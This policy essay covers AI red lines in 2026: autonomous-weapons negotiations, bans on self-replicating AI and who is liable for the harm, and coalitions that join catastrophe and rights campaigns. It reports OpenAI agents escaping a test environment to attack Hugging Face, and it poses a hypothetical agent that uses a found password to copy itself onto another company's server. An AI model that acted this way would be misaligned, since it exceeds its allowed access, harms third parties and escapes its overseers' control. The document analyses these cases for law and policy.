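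Some of the imagery is accurate, however. *Slaughterbots* showed small, cheap drones that find their own targets. This was a fair guess about the technology, though not yet about its use against individual people. The imagery is probably worst at conveying the danger of software that only recommends targets, because a list of names on a screen is hard to dramatize on film. Moffett considers the use of AI in strike decisions more controversial than killer robots, citing the girls' school in Minab, Iran, where an American strike killed more than 156 people. A US inquiry found that the school was still marked as part of a military compound from which it had been separated years earlier. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to that strike.

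The imagery probably did not cause the result in Geneva, because the delegates who blocked the mandate had followed the subject for years and were disputing the choice of verbs.

### Security interests and the consensus rule

The red line at issue in November was not well defined. Governments still disagreed about which weapons to ban, and the seven-country proposal and Schialer's both left that question to the negotiations. Russia objected less to a particular ban than to discussing a legal ban at all. A precise text might also have failed, but nobody tested one, so the November result does not prove that security interests defeat even a well-defined red line.

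Security interests mattered, since Russia and the United States are among the countries that have the technology. Those interests prevailed because the conference required consensus. Under majority voting, it would have easily approved negotiations on a binding treaty.

Supporters of two earlier bans solved this problem by leaving the CCW. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban of their own, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is even closer to the one against autonomous weapons. In November 2006 a CCW Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Norway started separate talks, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

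The CCW went on discussing cluster munitions until 2011, when the United States and others pushed for a weaker protocol. Dozens of countries that wanted the full ban rejected the protocol. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have the same veto and could use it in 2028 against a text that merely repeated existing law.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The treaties still had some effect on countries outside them, and the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. By early 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. These withdrawals are better evidence of the power of security interests than the vote in Geneva is, because the landmine ban was precise, widely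 accepted and already in force.

Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. An inspector can recognize a landmine, but the same drone can be remote-controlled one day and autonomous the next. Ukrainian investigators could examine the Zaporizhzhia drone's software only because nobody had encrypted it. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look for a treaty outside the CCW. Under such a treaty, the 98 supporters could ban the weapons for their own armies and forbid their companies to supply parts. That would not have stopped the Zaporizhzhia drone, because a Russian crew launched it and its computer was American.

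## Bans on self-replication and the question of who is responsible

A ban on self-copying AI, like a treaty on autonomous weapons, can leave open who is responsible for the harm. Chinese and Western scientists proposed such a ban in Beijing in March 2024, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in 2025, but their wordings differ on where the duty falls. According to Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Anthropic warned in October that self-replicating AI might come soon.

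### Two wordings of the same ban

Twenty-four experts signed the Beijing statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Bengio, Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The statement's five red lines all have an AI system as their grammatical subject. Under the first, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves and assists. If a legislature enacted that sentence unchanged, the legal duty would rest only on software, which cannot pay a fine, and not on any person or company.

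To enforce the red lines, the IDAIS scientists wanted developers to demonstrate compliance and governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also wanted governments to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard. A company could therefore lose customers abroad because its own government's rules were too lax. But the statement mentions neither a fine for a company whose model copies itself nor compensation for the owner of the computer that receives the copy.

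The first meeting in the series, held in England in October 2023, had produced a proposal that focused even more on the machine. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records a recommendation that crossing a red line should trigger the immediate shutdown of the AI system and all its copies. The developer would lose a valuable model but would not have to pay anyone.

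The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the scientists' consensus as the source of its self-replication example, but shifts the duty to developers. Its version prohibits "the development and deployment" of systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization."

| Text | Who holds the duty | What breaks the ban | Who bears the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
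| First scientists' meeting, 2023 | Not stated | An AI system crosses a line | The AI system, through shutdown |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | The AI system, though developers must show that it will comply | An AI system is able to copy itself without human approval and help | Countries with weak rules, through lost market access |
| Global Call, 2025 | Whoever develops and deploys the system | Developing and deploying it | Violators, through penalties from national regulators |

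The scientists probably never meant to hold machines responsible. According to Today in the Markets, Bengio combined both versions in one sentence, speaking of red lines "that no powerful AI system should cross" and that governments should impose on AI's development and deployment. Such loose wording is acceptable in a statement of principle, but a statute has to specify who is responsible.

The Global Call's wording has gaps too. It doesn't specify whose authorization counts, so a criminal who orders an agent to copy itself to a bank's server could claim to have authorized the copying. A court could also read "development and deployment" as requiring both steps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, so such a court might find that OpenAI had not deployed anything.

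### Blaming the machine or the nearest employee

Before an agent copies itself, a company decides what to train it to do, which passwords and networks it can reach, who monitors it, and whether to stop after a warning sign. Saying only that "the agent escaped" leaves out these decisions. This benefits the company by making an engineering failure look like bad luck rather than carelessness, and by making the product sound powerful.

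California made much the same argument when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state Attorney General's office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during its experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

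No court has ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI said it had improved its safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." But his office's complaint repeatedly uses the term "loss of control" and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a catastrophic one. Bonta's lawyers evidently saw no conflict between describing dangerous machine behavior and holding the company responsible for it.

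The grammar of such descriptions is one reason to worry about them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France," the verb presents the software as a speaker, and readers may infer an intention behind the words. They think grammar may strengthen the habit of inferring intentions without causing it. In a classic experiment, people who watched geometric shapes move described a scene of pursuit, fear and escape. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence while people set its objectives, limits and conditions of use.

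Calling an agent "rogue" may not lead people to blame its developer less. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, who works at a firm that advises on trials, expects that jurors may treat unexpected behavior by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Researchers could test this prediction by giving mock jurors the same facts with and without the word "rogue" and asking how much the company should pay.

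Blame can also fall on a person who had little power to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, while the nearest human operator takes the blame. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve had stuck open, but a control panel indicator showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

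A ban on copying "without explicit human authorization" could also expose someone to blame for a process they did not design. Suppose an employee clicks "allow" on an agent's fortieth permission request of the afternoon, and the agent uses that permission to copy itself. The company can then say that a human authorized the copying. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved targets in 20 seconds each were in a similar position. If lawmakers require only that "a human" be responsible, the wrong person may be punished.

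### An agent on someone else's server

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to an accounting firm, which runs it on its own computers to sort old records. The agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to copy itself to a web-hosting company's server. The copy overwrites customers' files, which costs the hosting company $400,000. Nobody told the agent to do any of this. The hosting company sues both the developer and the accounting firm in California.

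The hosting company could first sue for negligence. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and caused the injury by breaching it. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, so the outcome would depend largely on what each company knew. If the developer had seen the agent copy itself in tests and sold it anyway, the hosting company would have a strong case against it. If the accounting firm had ignored instructions to remove passwords from its records before using the agent, it might have to pay a share of the damages.

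Warnings about catastrophe would help the hosting company, because a developer that has warned for years that agents might copy themselves would struggle to convince a jury that this was unforeseeable. California makes this argument against OpenAI, which the state says has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is a problem for the responsibility claim, since a company's talk of dangerous machine behavior can be evidence against it.

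A red line could also help, if it named the developer. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. The hosting company could point to a violation by the developer under a statute with the Global Call's wording, but the presumption might not apply under one with the Beijing wording, because only the agent would have violated it.

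The second option is strict liability, under which the hosting company would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Strict liability applies to harm from certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. For a product claim, the hosting company would have to show that a defect in the agent caused the damage. It would not need to be the developer's customer, because California has allowed bystanders to bring such claims since 1969. The accounting firm would probably not be liable under this rule because it only used the agent.

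The main obstacle is that product liability does not apply to services. The National Law Review reports that a court treated a Character.AI chatbot as a product because the plaintiff objected to specific design features, but that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service." Plaintiffs can claim both strict product liability and negligence, as the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, do in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI. The agent in the example looks more like a product than ChatGPT does, because the accounting firm runs it on its own machines. Even so, a judge might regard the overwritten files as a purely financial loss, which plaintiffs usually cannot recover under either claim.

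### What AB 316 changes

*California AB 316* (State of California, 2025) removes one argument from both claims. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The state legislature added the law to the California Civil Code as *§ 1714.46* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Defendants had rarely used this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no successful use of it and described one well-known attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The responsibility claim therefore describes what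 companies tell the public better than it describes what happens in court.

The law also turned out narrower than some legislators had expected. In May 2025, the Assembly committee's analysis suggested that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. In September, the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defenses and evidence it would affect, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

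The developer in the example therefore cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent did. The two arguments may sound almost the same to a jury, but the second at least lets the hosting company ask what tests the developer ran. A developer that ran none would find it hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

No published ruling appears to have applied AB 316 yet. California's case against OpenAI relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. AB 316 might not fit that case easily, because it concerns harm to "the plaintiff," and the plaintiff is the people of California rather than Hugging Face.

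### Crimes without a criminal

The campaign against autonomous weapons has argued about an accountability gap for much longer. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by such a weapon, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in 2015. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, which is hard to prove when the weapon did something its commander did not expect.

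Opponents reply that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do has already acted recklessly. In 2019 the CCW's parties agreed that humans must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines," but they did not specify which humans.

The gap is smaller for commercial software, since the hosting company can win damages without showing that anyone meant to harm it. The gap reappears in criminal law, because American hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at either company in the example intended that. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by several US senators to impose criminal as well as civil liability on the makers and users of advanced AI. Such a criminal law would need a standard like recklessness, because otherwise it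 could imprison an engineer for something no one could have prevented.

### Legal personhood for AI

The word "rogue" would matter more if AI systems were legal persons. An employer is liable for harm that employees cause while doing their jobs, but usually not for harm they cause outside those jobs. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of a rogue AI system would one day use the same defense. AB 316 should make this difficult in California, because it bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

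Making machines liable has had serious supporters. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. The best argument for it is that victims could be paid even when no human was at fault, provided the machine had its own funds or insurance.

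But strict liability and compulsory insurance can achieve that without creating a new kind of legal person. If the hosting company won its $400,000 claim against an agent that owned nothing, it would collect nothing, while the developer kept its profits. Companies could even set up such agents to limit their own liability.

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. The warning is persuasive about liability but less so about rights, because the law can grant rights without imposing liability, as it does for newborns. If an AI system ever deserved some protection from mistreatment, a legislature could provide it and still make the developer pay for the damage the system caused.

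### Behavior that nobody intended

Supporters of behavior-based red lines can reply that a machine's behavior only triggers a duty that people already have. If a tiger escapes and mauls a neighbor, its owner is liable however strong the cage was, and an exact description of what the tiger did is no excuse. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, describes how California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026 after a series of traffic violations. Waymo bore the consequences of its cars' behavior.

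Bans on uses of AI would also miss some of the most dangerous behavior. The accounting firm in the example wanted tidy records. California's lawyers say OpenAI's models often take destructive or deceptive steps to complete the tasks people give them, but they do not accuse OpenAI of ordering the attack on Hugging Face. In either case, it would be hard to identify who violated a law against using AI to break into computers.

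Legislators could instead regulate the developer's conduct, for instance by requiring secure test environments. That keeps the duty on people, but a company could meet every requirement and still lose control of an agent that found a weakness the requirements did not address. A ban that applies whenever a system copies itself would also cover that case.

Some proposals do fit the critics' description. Lee's *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) defines red lines by the priorities a model reveals when it has to choose between values. A model would cross one of these lines by ranking power among its top five priorities. Lee tested the method on seven models with about 397,000 forced choices, and treats the results as warning signs that call for further assessment. A regulator might find such a test useful, but the test alone does not specify what a developer must do or what happens if the developer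 fails to do it.

### A ban that names the developer

A behavior-based ban that kept responsibility with people would need provisions along these lines:

1. Nobody may train, test, release or run an AI system without first showing a regulator that the system, or the environment around it, prevents it from copying itself to any computer whose owner has not agreed.
2. If the system makes such a copy anyway, its developer has broken the law, even if nobody intended or foresaw the copying. Anyone who modified the system in a way that made the copying possible is liable too.
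3. The developer must notify the regulator and the computer's owner within 24 hours, stop every copy it can reach and preserve its records.
4. The developer must compensate the owner without proof of carelessness and must carry insurance for this. It may recover a share from a user who disabled a safeguard, or from an attacker.
5. An employee who approved one of the agent's actions is not liable unless the company gave that employee enough time, information and authority to refuse.
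6. The same duties apply to public authorities, including defense and intelligence agencies.

The first provision replaces "human authorization" with consent from the person whose computer is at stake, so a criminal can't give permission for them. It also covers testing, so it would have applied to OpenAI in July. Because the provision takes the model's environment into account, a developer could comply by isolating a model whose behavior it can't yet guarantee. The fifth provision is meant to prevent a moral crumple zone, and the sixth rules out a national-security exemption.

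A company that pays for every incident has a reason not to look for incidents or report them. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Much lower fines for companies that report promptly would weaken this incentive, though victims should receive full compensation either way.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. A stranger could strip out a model's safeguards two years after its release and let it replicate. If the developer had to pay for the damage, few companies would publish their models, and independent researchers would lose access to them. If only the stranger had to pay, the company whose servers the model ran on might never find anyone to sue. A compensation fund financed by all developers would ensure that victims were paid, but a careless developer would pay little more than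 a careful one.

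## Proposals for a common agenda

The campaigns to ban mass surveillance and to ban self-copying AI are usually separate. In 2026 several coalitions tried to combine both sets of concerns in one text. The most prominent is The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a short declaration that 16 people signed on March 27. Nelson Mandela founded The Elders, a group that includes former presidents and prime ministers, to promote peace, justice and human rights (Austin, *Mandela's Legacy in Action*).

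### Who signed The Elders' declaration

Five signatories once led their countries, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, who chairs The Elders, and Mary Robinson of Ireland. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell are among the best-known researchers who warn that people could lose control of AI. Three others have mostly studied what AI already does to society: AI Now Institute co-founder Kate Crawford, anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and former White House science official Alondra Nelson. Maria Ressa, Marietje Schaake, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, also signed.

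The Elders do not name a drafter, so outsiders cannot tell which side proposed which sentence. The list of signatories includes no organizations, so Crawford's signature does not commit the AI Now Institute, and Bengio's does not commit the groups that campaign against extinction.

The signatories call for urgent action in three areas. The first is peace and security, where they object that armies are putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that these systems already enable violations of international law. The second is the rule of law and human rights, where they list mass surveillance, discrimination, the erosion of civil liberties and political misinformation. The third is the environment, where they point to data centers that use more electricity than entire countries and drain water from regions short of it.

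The passage on armies ends with the only sentence about catastrophe, which warns that "the biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic." This placement partly answers the complaint that worry about CBRN weapons hides armies' own use of AI. The signatories also want to broaden "AI safety" to include social, political and economic effects.

The text that Bengio and Russell signed does not mention loss of control, self-replication or extinction, so it omits the danger they are best known for warning about. It does include surveillance and discrimination, which negotiators elsewhere have tended to drop. Judging by the wording alone, the critics of catastrophe-focused red lines got more of what they wanted.

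The signatories ask for very little that anyone could check. They call for a more inclusive global dialogue with an essential role for the UN, but they propose no ban, deadline or enforcement body. They also reject the arguments that technology moves too fast to regulate, that companies will regulate themselves and that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. The Elders' own program is more specific about autonomous weapons. According to their *artificial intelligence* page, they support negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

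### Two assemblies

The People's AI Assembly in New York on October 19 had a wide range of speakers, but most came from one side of the dispute. The AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, hosted the event and announced it in *Join the People's AI Assembly in New York City on October 19*. The AI Now Institute's summary of Coda Story's article on the event, "Who will get to define the danger?", describes a crowd that spilled onto the balconies, laughed at Mayor Zohran Mamdani's jokes and cheered Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission. The writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein also spoke.

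They all opposed the power of AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein described resistance to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power." That description is broad enough to cover electricity bills, jobs and surveillance. It could also cover loss of control, since a few executives decide how fast to build systems they may not be able to contain, but none of the speakers in the summary is a researcher known for warning about that risk. The Assembly resembles an earlier coalition of more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and other groups, which launched a People's AI Action Plan in July 2025 to oppose a White House plan that the AI Now Institute said Big Tech had written.

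The Future of Life Institute built a coalition that includes both sides. In March 2026 it issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of 33 principles. The endorsers include ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on human rights. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) reported that the left-wing senator and the former Trump adviser would appear on September 15 at the institute's Washington assembly, which aimed to get Congress to act faster.

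The principles seem to have caused little argument. According to *Pro human ai declaration fli*, a web copy of a report from The Verge, 94 percent of attendees at the drafting meeting supported even the least popular one. One participant was surprised at how quickly people agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not become a legal person.

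Agreement that high can mean that the organizers found real common ground or that they left out divisive issues. One endorsement suggests they did some of the latter. The Project Liberty Institute signed in support of the overall vision but noted that provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies, which determine who pays for harm and who loses market power, "will need elaboration."

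### Harms that add up

Some scholars think the two sides have more than a tactical reason to form a coalition, because they are worried about the same thing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to extinction or a decline that humanity can't recover from. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

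In the second hypothesis, AI first causes serious but local damage, for example to a country's elections, its labor market or people's trust in its officials. These kinds of damage interact, since people who have lost their jobs to software may also be easier targets for disinformation. Institutions lose the capacity to recover, and a fairly modest shock then spreads from one weakened system to the next.

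Kasirzadeh lists surveillance as a social risk because it erodes people's privacy and their trust in government. Suppose a city has tracked its residents with AI for ten years, and many of them now avoid clinics and public offices. When an epidemic arrives, they do not come forward for testing. A ban on mass surveillance would have left the city better prepared for the epidemic, even though surveillance did not cause it.

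In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, this distinction is mistaken, because enough of the harms Gebru warns about could together produce the outcome Hinton fears.

The weak point is that Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage a society can absorb, so there is no way to tell whether a given camera network brings anyone closer to collapse. There is some reason to doubt that surveillance has this effect, since East Germany watched its citizens intensively for four decades and the state then fell peacefully. Surveillance may also make a regime more stable, which is a different danger.

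### Present AI as a risk factor

That other danger fits better with the account in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which borrows the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor need not itself threaten humanity's survival, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy humanity but could push governments to build or use weapons that would.

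Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about catastrophes that AI causes. For Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, the final disaster can be a nuclear war or a pandemic in which no AI system takes part. They trace how existing AI shifts power in three relationships:

- Between states, fear of falling behind in AI can discourage cooperation and safety precautions and attract money to autonomous weapons.
- Between states and companies, firms can resist laws they dislike. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine during a dispute over a law that would make them pay for news.
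- Between states and citizens, facial recognition, predictive policing and software that claims to read emotions give governments more knowledge of individuals and more power over them.

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a dystopia from which humanity never escapes. A surveillance ban would lower that risk, because a government that can identify every opponent early is harder to remove. People can accept this argument without believing in superintelligence.

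Treating surveillance as a risk factor gives a donor who cares only about catastrophe a reason to fund work on it, but perhaps not a very strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surveillance ban would cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship this century from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and that the same money spent on vaccines would cut the chance of an equally bad pandemic from 3 percent to 2 percent. The donor would choose the vaccines. The donor would compare surveillance with everything else that affects humanity's survival, and would give little weight to a police force that scans the faces of one small religious minority, however clearly it violates human rights law.

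The argument can also turn against the ban, since someone who fears engineered pandemics might count some surveillance as protection.

### Agreeing on a ban without agreeing why

Both theories require one side to accept the other's concern as part of its own. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a less demanding approach, borrowed from constitutional law. In an "incompletely theorized agreement," people settle on a rule and set aside their dispute about the reasons for it. They think this suits cases where the dispute is unlikely to end soon and both sides share an urgent practical problem. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which governments with very different philosophies adopted one list of rights.

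A surveillance ban could work the same way. Legislators might forbid public authorities to use AI to track people whom they do not suspect of anything. A human rights lawyer would support this because such tracking fails the proportionality test, and a researcher who fears a permanent dictatorship would support it for that reason. Neither would have to persuade the other. The three theories promise the two sides different things:

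| Theory | What rights advocates gain from the ban | What people focused on catastrophe gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Their subject counts as part of existential risk | A society that can absorb more shocks |
| Risk factor (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen) | An argument for money from catastrophe-focused donors | A lower chance of a dictatorship that nobody can remove |
| Agreement without shared reasons (Stix and Maas) | More allies, with no need to accept extinction scenarios | More allies, with no need to play down extinction |

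A shared legal ground such as the right to life would be a fourth route, though courts have yet to apply it to AI.

Leaving out the reasons is a problem because people need them to settle hard cases. If someone released an engineered virus, the government might want to track everyone's movements by phone to find contacts of the sick. The researcher might ask for an exemption, and the lawyer might refuse one or demand strict limits. Their agreement couldn't resolve this, because they never discussed what the ban was for. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are stopgaps and that vague wording can hide a lack of real convergence.

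New York's data center moratorium raises a similar problem. Residents who want lower electricity bills and people who want slower AI progress can both support it. If a company then builds the same data center in Texas, the residents still get what they wanted, but AI progress hardly slows.

Stix and Maas argue from three older technologies that experts have more influence when they are united. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field to a caricature. Biologists did better at Asilomar in 1975, when they agreed on standards for recombinant DNA experiments. So did the scientists whose work against missile defenses helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are better evidence for uniting on a concrete measure than for uniting on a long list. At Asilomar, for example, the organizers deliberately kept biological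 warfare off the agenda, which made it easier to agree on laboratory safety.

### Who decides what comes first

A legislature has to rank proposals that a common agenda can simply list, and the New York City Council had to do so in the autumn of 2026. After the September warnings from an AI researcher and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Speaker Julie Menin called a rare hearing of the whole council for October 5. *Rally* (2026), an appeal from the New York City Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), urged people to protest there. The organizers objected that Menin had put a set of vague new AI bills on the agenda although the council already had bills before it that would protect people from "real harms, right now."

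Members of the group also wrote a guide for people who wanted to testify. The DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) suggests talking about electricity bills, facial recognition that helps the police and immigration officers, and software that sets prices using surveillance data. It contrasts these with extinction "in the distant future," although some of the September warnings concerned the very near term.

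This is better evidence for the diversion claim than most, because council time is scarce and the new bills competed directly with older ones. However, it comes from one side and predates the hearing. The organizers say that only Meta agreed to send a representative without the threat of a subpoena, so the alarm about extinction also created an opportunity for opponents of facial recognition to speak at a hearing attended by the largest AI companies. A coalition of both camps could have used that opportunity, but only if its members had already agreed on which bills to pass first.

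Some people worried about catastrophe suggest starting with a measure that would serve everyone. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites polling that found 89 percent of British people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 84 percent worried that their government cared more about the tech industry than about public safety. Such a regulator could inspect both hiring software and frontier models. The dispute over priorities would then be about how to divide its budget. A director with 50 inspectors, for example, would have to decide how many to send to AI laboratories and how many to police forces. A law could reserve a minimum share for each.

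### Which items negotiators cut

Rights advocates have good reason to fear that their half of a joint list will be dropped in negotiation. The drafters of the EU's code moved discrimination off the compulsory list, and surveillance is missing from the Global Call's six areas. The Elders' March declaration avoided this, but The Elders did not have to negotiate it with a government. Four months later, Santos signed The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons by Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican. There is nothing wrong with a separate text on the gravest danger, but this one was easier to write partly because it did not have to cover the whole March agenda.

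The best reply is that a coalition can make its support conditional. Members who care most about loss of control could promise in advance to oppose any treaty that drops the surveillance ban, and rights advocates could make the matching promise. The governments that refused a weak protocol on cluster munitions showed that such a threat can be credible. But a researcher who thinks AI might soon kill everyone would have to reject a treaty against that danger because it did not cover police cameras, and I doubt many would keep the promise.

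### Whether catastrophe talk serves the companies

Some critics would refuse such a coalition on any terms. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the extinction story as imposed by the AI industry itself. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that the story's success leaves Anthropic and OpenAI poised for maximum profit. To someone who holds this view, signing a joint text would help advertise the companies' products.

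Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated accounts of what AI can do have encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready, and that they make people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. AI's progress in 2026 has made many of those accounts look less exaggerated, but a nurse or an intelligence officer can still trust a capable model too much. A joint declaration could reduce this danger by describing where AI fails as well as how powerful it may become.

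Other writers on the left think their side should join in. Futrelle (2026) concluded in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. He published it the same day Lennard called the executives' warnings a distraction. A writer for Common Dreams argued that progressives cannot dismiss superintelligence as science fiction "while the industry treats superintelligence as a business plan."

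The most direct reply is *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), by someone who describes running Mamdani's general election campaign before becoming an adviser to Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for AI regulation. The post argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce AI companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally when it matters. It treats denied health benefits, lost jobs and chatbots in schools as harms that weaken society's resilience to catastrophe, which is close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis in campaign language.

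This argument is convincing about a pause, but less so about licensing. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford inspections that would keep a small rival out of the market, and might earn more without that competition. Critics who suspect that catastrophe talk serves the companies can therefore decide which joint proposals to support by asking whether the largest companies would lose money or power if each one became law.

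### Effects on texts and votes

There is little evidence so far that a broad alliance has changed a law or a treaty. Eight months after The Elders' declaration, the Paris Declaration still left out human rights. A week after Sanders and Bannon were due to share a stage, President Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to a post that Merchant reproduces. Bannon's support had evidently not changed the president's position, and nobody has documented that it changed a vote in Congress.

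The campaign against autonomous weapons, which human-rights organizations share with the Future of Life Institute, has won the most support from governments. Nobody can separate the alliance's influence on that support from the influence of the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. Unlike the signatories of The Elders' declaration, the campaigners had the advantage of a specific demand that a government had to vote for or against.
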